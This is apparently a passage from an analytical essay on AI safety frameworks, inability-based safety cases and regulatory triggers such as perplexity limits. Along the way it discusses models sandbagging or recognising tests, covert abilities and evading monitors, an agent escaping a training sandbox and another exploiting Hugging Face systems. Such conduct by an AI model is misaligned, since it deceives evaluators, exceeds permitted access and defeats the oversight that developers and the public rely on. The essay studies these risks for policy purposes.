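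Both cases show that a single change, once someone has accepted it, can cause enormous damage before anyone reacts. However, Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm. Both cases were also accidents, so they don't show that a deliberate saboteur would go unnoticed.

The rest of the list mostly concerns whether the tests measured what the model could do:

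- DeepMind did not define "basic situational awareness" precisely, which left room to choose tasks that the model would fail.
- The stealth tasks were deliberately less realistic than the real thing and did not separate stealth from other abilities.
- The situational awareness tasks were narrow, and nothing in them guarded against sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance.
- A model with situational awareness might recognise that it was in a test and behave differently.
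- The human scores used for comparison were noisy, and on two of the five tasks the comparison came out the other way round.
- Tools, memory and accumulated context might give the model stealth that it lacked in the tests.

These weaknesses determine how much a failed test should change anyone's mind. Suppose a model that lacks stealth always fails the tests, while one that has it fails half the time, because the tasks are unrealistic or because it recognises them. Someone who was 50% confident that the model lacks stealth should be only 67% confident after seeing it fail. If a model with stealth would fail just 5% of the time, the same failure should raise their confidence to 95%. The April reviewers gave no such numbers because they thought any estimates would be too subjective. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but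 only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in actual use.

They also found no clear statement of how long the case was meant to hold. This matters more than usual because customers want some of the abilities in question. An assistant that understands its own situation is more useful, so DeepMind was presumably working to remove the limit its safety case relied on. In the August study's remedy, the imaginary manufacturer's own safety case lasts three months, and if the company switches to a newer Gemini, it must check the claim again before the model can add code to its products.

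The reviewers set out to find fault, as reviewers of a safety case should, and DeepMind had already published its tests and named several of the weaknesses itself. It is unclear whether the company used the case to decide anything. In August, Barrett and colleagues added that the case was closer to a control argument, since it assumed that DeepMind's staff would be overseeing the model. Customers who buy access don't get that oversight. Barrett and colleagues also expected genuine inability arguments to stop working for the most capable systems.

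### How long a negative result counts

A safety framework is a company's policy for testing its models and deciding what protections they need. It usually defines thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger protections. A negative test result indicates that a model is below a threshold, and the company then has to decide how long to rely on that result.

The margin below the threshold should be larger than the progress that developers might make before the next test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains figures that make this concrete. As an illustration of normal progress, Anthropic supposes that "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation in training with how efficiently it is used, grows ninefold in a year. If the next test is *T* years away and effective compute grows by a factor of *g* per year, the margin has to be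 at least

*gᵀ*.

With *g* = 9 and a test every six months, progress between tests is a factor of 3. Anthropic once used a margin of 6, which would have been ample. But if progress runs at double that rate, which Anthropic puts at 81-fold a year, six months brings a factor of 9, and a model could pass one test and be well over the threshold by the next. A fixed margin therefore matters most when progress speeds up, but it is also least reliable then.

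These are the main provisions in three companies' policies:

| Policy | Date | What prompts a new assessment | Margin below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | September 2023 | Three months passing | A factor of 6 |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | October 2024 | Four times the effective compute, or six months of improvements made after the main training | "Sufficiently far" below, with informal forecasts |
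| OpenAI, version 2 | April 2025 | New evidence, among other things | Protections begin at "High", one level below "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind, as applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | The next regular round of testing | An "alert threshold" below the danger level |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | July 2026 | A much more capable public model, or an internal one that poses significantly more risk; a general report every three to six months | No fixed margin |

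DeepMind's rule is the clearest statement of how a margin works. According to the April reviewers, the company sets the alert threshold low enough that if a model stays below it, DeepMind can assume that no model it develops before the next round of testing will reach the danger level. This forecast is only as reliable as the company's estimate of its own progress.

Anthropic's rules have become less exact over time. It lengthened the interval between tests in 2024 because testing every three months had left its staff too little time to test well. It dropped the factor of 6 because nobody could confidently predict how large a margin was necessary. It also replaced a rule to spend 1% of compute on elicitation with a requirement that testers match the effort potential attackers would make. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, without giving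 a figure.

These changes had practical reasons. In a public log of the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late in 2024 and that some tests lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. Without such prompting, a model can look considerably weaker than it is, though Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

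Under version 3.4, a general report can describe Anthropic's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may be six months away, so readers may be relying on information that is seven months old. Anthropic must produce a separate analysis of a much more capable model when it releases one publicly, and of an internal model within 30 days of deciding that it poses significantly greater risks. These requirements address risks from new models better than risks from new ways of using existing ones.

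OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties protections to two levels of ability. A model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm is rated High, and OpenAI won't release it without adequate safeguards. A model that could open up new routes is rated Critical and needs safeguards during development as well. According to The Decoder, OpenAI can reopen an assessment when new data appears, and uses automated tests to keep up with frequent model updates.

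Buhl and colleagues sketch a stricter arrangement. Their example safety case allows for one year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, plus a certain amount of further training. Once people have used up that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. The sketch also requires the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people to be less than one in ten million per year.

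An inability argument can hardly meet that risk limit by itself. If the allowance has even a 1% chance of proving too small within the year, the chance of disaster in that event has to be below one in 100,000, since 0.01 × 0.00001 is one in ten million. Judging by the planning record, a measured limit on planning is far less than 99% likely to last a year, so the developer would need other protections in case the model turns out to be capable.

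Anthropic now recommends in its policy that when an AI system could plausibly sabotage important work, its developer should make a strong argument that it won't. At first this argument can rely heavily on the system's limited abilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer should add monitoring, restrictions on what the system can access, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive.

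### When developers could no longer rule out a capability

Developers have found it harder to show that their models fall below capability thresholds. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, OpenAI announced more testing and stronger safeguards. A model reaches Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold if it can fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". It had said much the same about the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. The assessments also depended more on subjective judgment than the company wanted.

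If a model had passed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how the model might pursue goals of its own and what the company had done to prevent this. Anthropic had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 rather than rely on its doubtful finding that the model was below the threshold. This seems a sensible response to weak evidence of inability, because the protection no longer depends on getting the threshold exactly right.

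OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High in cybersecurity. In August 2026, after a few days of new test results and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it was halting any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training and testing.

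OpenAI acted because it could not show that Astra lacked Critical-level capability, without waiting for proof that the model had reached that level. A safety case should place the burden of proof on showing that a model is incapable.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which appeared eleven days later, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold at publication. Part of the reason was a separate incident in which an OpenAI agent had exploited systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. It also said it needed a broader approach than its existing framework and would revise that framework.

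Burdens like these give a developer a reason to keep relying on a negative result for as long as it can. Goemans and colleagues warned that testers might feel pressure to choose tasks the model does badly on. Outside review is one safeguard. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the evaluators had access to extensive non-public data. They agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

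Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed, also shows how much less such arguments now rely on inability. Of the eight claims in the part on misaligned models, one is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Others concern whether the models have harmful tendencies and whether Anthropic's protections would stop them. The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibilities that the models have stronger covert abilities than it believes, that abilities change suddenly as models grow, and that models recognise tests more often than it thinks.

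On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted safety and security measures to keep pace with development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if a model was about to reach the next level and adequate protections weren't ready. Since February 2026, the policy has required a delay only in certain situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, but the company can still choose to pause in others.

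### Classical planning scores in safety frameworks

None of these decisions depended on results from Blocksworld, a block-stacking test of planning. Anthropic's policy names no planning benchmark, and no developer's framework seems to use scores on classical planning tests. A model therefore does not cross a threshold by outperforming the best planning program or gain an exemption by failing to stack blocks.

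Planning matters in the frameworks. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, which is planning in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also lists "long-range autonomy" among the abilities the company was still developing tests for. OpenAI judged Astra on its coding and cybersecurity results, which are much closer to the harm than block-stacking tests are.

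The sixth step of Clymer and colleagues' argument fails if an AI thinks of a harmful strategy that the red team missed. They propose measuring the AI's planning ability to show that this is unlikely. A suitable test would have to measure whether the AI can come up with a strategy that nobody has described to it. Blocksworld can't test this, because its task description lists every action in advance.

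Anyone arguing from planning scores to low risk therefore has to supply the missing steps. For example, a sceptic in August 2024 might have noted that the best language models solved fewer than one in twenty Mystery Blocksworld tasks, and concluded that such models could not break into a bank. To make this a safety case, the sceptic would have to explain why a model that fails at restacking disguised blocks would also fail to find and exploit a weakness in the bank's software. The sceptic would also have to fine-tune the models on disguised tasks and show that they still failed, even when they could use a planning program. The case would also need an end date, and even two months would have been too long if it covered new models, because o1-preview exceeded the one-in-twenty limit in September.

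The lack of planning scores in the frameworks doesn't prove that such scores are useless as evidence. Developers may have preferred tests that resemble the harm more closely, and a planning test might still predict some dangerous ability.

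## How much weight policy should give to current limits

A company can change its safety framework within weeks of a surprising test result. A legislature usually needs months or years, so it has to decide beforehand how much to rely on current models' limits. People disagree sharply about this, and only partly because they disagree about how capable the models are.

### Waiting for demonstrated capability

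The best-known case against basing legislation on forecasts is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society gradually, and Narayanan puts the timescale at decades in slides of the same title.

Narayanan and Kapoor's policy argument starts from the claim that nobody can put a well-founded probability on an AI catastrophe, and it doesn't depend on what models fail at. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. AI risk has neither a record of similar cases nor an exact model, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.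 On this view, requiring a licence to build a model needs a much stronger justification than paying for research on defences.

They recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from whatever happens. Many of their proposals, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, would help under almost any view of AI's future. They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They think such policies are unenforceable and would leave a few companies or governments as single points of failure.

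*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's later clarification, warns policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction". Their position is also narrower than its title suggests. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, they object to aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but not to laws about harms that AI already causes.

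The difficulty of forecasting a catastrophe gives surprisingly little support to the argument from planning failure, because "Models will still be bad at planning in 2030" is also a prediction. If nobody can justify a probability of catastrophe, it is hard to see how anyone could justify much confidence that a limit will last. Someone who wants to wait, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give, should drop the Persistence premise and argue instead that institutions will cope when models get better at planning.

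Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations won't trust a system with important decisions until it has behaved well in less important ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would be switched off long before it ran a factory. The weak point is that a model can cause trouble before anyone adopts it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the company noticed and stopped, as they would expect. That's a fair reply, provided the first serious incident is small enough to learn from.

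### Acting before the evidence is complete

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains that waiting for perfect evidence isn't always possible, but acting on too little evidence carries its own risks. The report doesn't choose between waiting and acting. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026* that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

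Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, comes closer to taking a side than the report does. In AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, he calls the gap between the pace of AI and the ability to build safeguards "a critical challenge". The release also says that models can change their behaviour depending on the setting, which makes them harder to test. If so, waiting may not produce better evidence.

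Others go further. In the comments on the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) says that with so much uncertainty and such high risk, the right first step is to stop all training until developers have agreed on rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable but wants development to go slowly enough to be safe.

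The planning record supports the view that models' abilities can improve faster than legislatures can respond. A legislature that started drafting a law when o1-preview's score jumped on Mystery Blocksworld would have been far too late for that model. It doesn't follow that harm arrives as quickly as ability does.

The main trouble with acting on incomplete evidence is knowing when to stop. Evidence about new technology is always incomplete, so if that alone justified a halt, it would do so at every level of capability. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, writes that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that halting progress and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder. These are good objections to a general halt, but they are much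 weaker against measures that impose little burden, such as incident reporting, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want.

### Rules written now that take effect later

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model shows a certain capability, the developer will have certain protections in place before going further. Company safety frameworks already work roughly like this. A law could do the same, with an obligation that would take effect only if a model showed the capability.

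Such a rule is attractive because people can agree on it without agreeing on a forecast. A sceptic who expects models to stay incapable should expect the rule to impose very little burden, and someone who expects the capability next year will have a rule ready. Leicht favours starting early for a practical reason: he expects governments to try to control the pace of AI before long, and thinks they will adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody has worked out a better one.

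OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a rule of this kind in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. They want evolving limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Amodei has outlined legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models.

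But an if-then rule depends on its trigger. Constantin points out that the OpenAI essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the essay, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That's harsh, but it will be hard to rebut until someone supplies those details.

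Even a precise trigger can fail. A law that took effect when a model solved half of the trip-planning tasks would have treated GPT-5.4 as incapable, probably only because the model counted travel days differently from the answer key. AAP includes a statement recommending if-then commitments while acknowledging that risk management still has few quantitative benchmarks.

### One decision over six months and three years

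Suppose a legislature is considering a precaution against something that models can't yet do. If the limit has a median life of 24 months, the survival formula gives a 16% chance that it falls within 6 months and a 65% chance that it falls within 36 months. If the limit falls, there is a 2% chance of a harm that costs 1,000 units. The precaution costs 5 units and, for simplicity, prevents the harm completely. All these numbers are illustrative.

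The expected loss from doing nothing is

*P*(the limit falls) × 0.02 × 1,000.

Over 6 months, the expected loss from waiting is 0.16 × 20, or about 3 units, which is less than the precaution costs. Over 36 months it is 0.65 × 20, or 13 units, which is much more. So the same evidence supports waiting if the legislature will decide again in six months, and acting if its decision must stand for three years. The two options have the same expected cost when the limit has a 25% chance of falling, which happens at about ten months.

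The three-year answer depends less on how long a limit lasts than the six-month answer does. Judging by the planning record, the median life of a limit is about 13 months, with a range from 6 to 40. At 13 months, the expected loss over half a year rises to 5.5 units, which makes acting the slightly better choice even over that short period. At 40 months, the expected loss over three years is still about 9 units.

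However, the calculation treats the 5 units as a single payment. If the precaution costs 5 units every six months, it costs 30 over three years, and waiting is cheaper in both cases. A precaution that is mostly a one-off expense, such as building a testing laboratory, is therefore easier to justify early than one that slows down every product.

The 2% chance of harm is the most doubtful number. Over three years, acting costs less than waiting if the chance is above about 0.8%; over six months, it does so only if the chance is above about 3.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the calculation can't settle the argument if sensible people's estimates range from 0.1% to 10%. But given these costs, a legislature that declines to give a number and does nothing for three years is still behaving as if the chance were below about 0.8%, and it should be willing to defend that.

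#### Early warning

Now suppose someone monitors the models, and let *d* be the chance that a warning comes in time to take the precaution before any harm. The legislature then pays for the precaution only if the limit falls and the warning works. The expected cost of waiting becomes

*P*(the limit falls) × [5*d* + 20(1 − *d*)],

plus whatever the monitoring costs.

| Choice | Expected cost over 6 months | Expected cost over 36 months |
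|---|---|---|
| Act now | 5 | 5 |
| Wait without a warning | 3.2 | 13 |
| Wait, warning works half the time | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| Wait, warning works nine times in ten | 1.0 | 4.2 |

Over three years, waiting becomes the better choice if the probability that the warning works, *d*, is above about 82%. That standard is demanding because a warning that comes too late counts as a failure. If the legislature needs 18 months to pass a law after the alarm, *d* could be close to zero no matter how good the tests are. An if-then law already in force removes that delay, which seems to me the best argument for writing one early.

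Sudden jumps in planning performance, like o1-preview's, remain a problem. People watching for gradual improvement had no warning of that jump, though testers with access to the model before its release would have had some.

#### Decisions that can be undone

A warning is also useful only if someone can still act on it, and nobody can recall the copies of a model once its developer has published the weights. If withdrawal is the only precaution that would work, publishing the weights makes *d* zero, and waiting three years again results in a loss of 13 units. The decision also covers a longer period, because people can keep using the copies indefinitely.

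Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open releases and also want policymakers to be ready to change course. These positions are in tension because a published model can't be taken back. They would presumably answer that many defences lie outside the model, for instance in the systems an attacker would target, and still work after publication. That is plausible for some harms but doubtful for others.

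Precautions can be reversible too. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish risks that further research could show to be zero from risks that stay uncertain until the event. Their example of the first kind is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 it seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. They also count catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as a risk of the first kind.

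Say the 2% chance of harm is of this kind. There is a 90% chance that the harm can't happen at all and a 10% chance that it follows a fifth of the time, and research will settle which is true within a year. The precaution costs 1 unit to set up and 4 more spread evenly over three years. A law that lapses after a year if the research is reassuring costs

1 + 1.33 + 0.1 × 2.67 ≈ 2.6 units

on average, instead of 5. Waiting a year for the research leaves a 29% chance that the limit falls in the meantime, for an expected loss of 5.9 units. So if the uncertainty really can be resolved, it supports a temporary law better than it supports waiting. The hard part is making the law lapse, and an expiry date in the text would help.

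### Perplexity as a trigger

An if-then rule needs some way to tell when a capability has arrived, but the people drafting it may not know which capability to name. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's progress chart (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). If the rule uses a general measure instead, its drafters don't have to guess which capability will matter.

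OpenAI's chief scientist suggested one on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. For a text of *N* tokens, the pretraining loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(each token, given the tokens before it),

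where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *eᴸ*, and lower is better. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when *L* reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he says he doesn't know what they will be. With natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

He proposed common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would not cross until people could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Altman and Brockman took up perplexity in their essay eight days later. Perplexity has one clear advantage over tests like Blocksworld because, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, pretraining loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

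Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 describes them in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

The first is that pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on a general capability score:

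| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

The planning record strongly supports the same point. If the loss of o1-preview, the early version of o1, was also close to GPT-4o's, a rule tied to loss would have missed the largest jump in the record. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply. Over those nearly three years, the models' planning scores rose greatly.

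Kaplan's second objection is that a company could raise a model's perplexity at almost no cost, without making the model weaker. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the comic example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. One could surely build such a model, and it would presumably predict ordinary text badly. They still think perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and that a perplexity limit would be worth having, though other ways of slowing development would be better.

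Even honest companies would have trouble comparing scores. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 690, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.69 per token, and the one that splits it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.53. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this particular problem, and OpenAI staff replied that adjusting the measure wasn't hard.

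The third drawback is that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely than pretraining to make models depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds that capability rose 52% as fast among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity as among the best open models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If that carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov doubts, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. If capability limits then lasted about twice as long, with a median life of 46 months instead of 24, the expected loss over three years in the worked decision would fall from 13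 units to about 8, which is still more than the precaution costs.

These criticisms rule out perplexity as the only trigger. They apply less to Pachocki's proposal, because he wanted other measurements as well and, according to Larsen and colleagues, had already acknowledged that perplexity ignores later training and that companies are difficult to compare. Kaplan would also measure overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

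Letting any one of several measures trigger the rule catches more dangerous models but also causes more false alarms. Suppose each measure misses a dangerous model 30% of the time and raises a false alarm over a harmless one 10% of the time. With three independent measures, the chance that all of them miss falls to 2.7%, but the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 27%. In the worked decision, a false alarm wastes 5 units and a miss loses 20 on average, so three measures are better than one unless dangerous models are rare.

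Real measures aren't independent, though. A model that recognises a test and holds back could lower its scores for both overall capability and evading monitoring. It would have much less chance to distort its pretraining loss, which developers calculate directly from the probabilities it assigns to ordinary text. That's a reason to keep perplexity on the list even though it missed o1.
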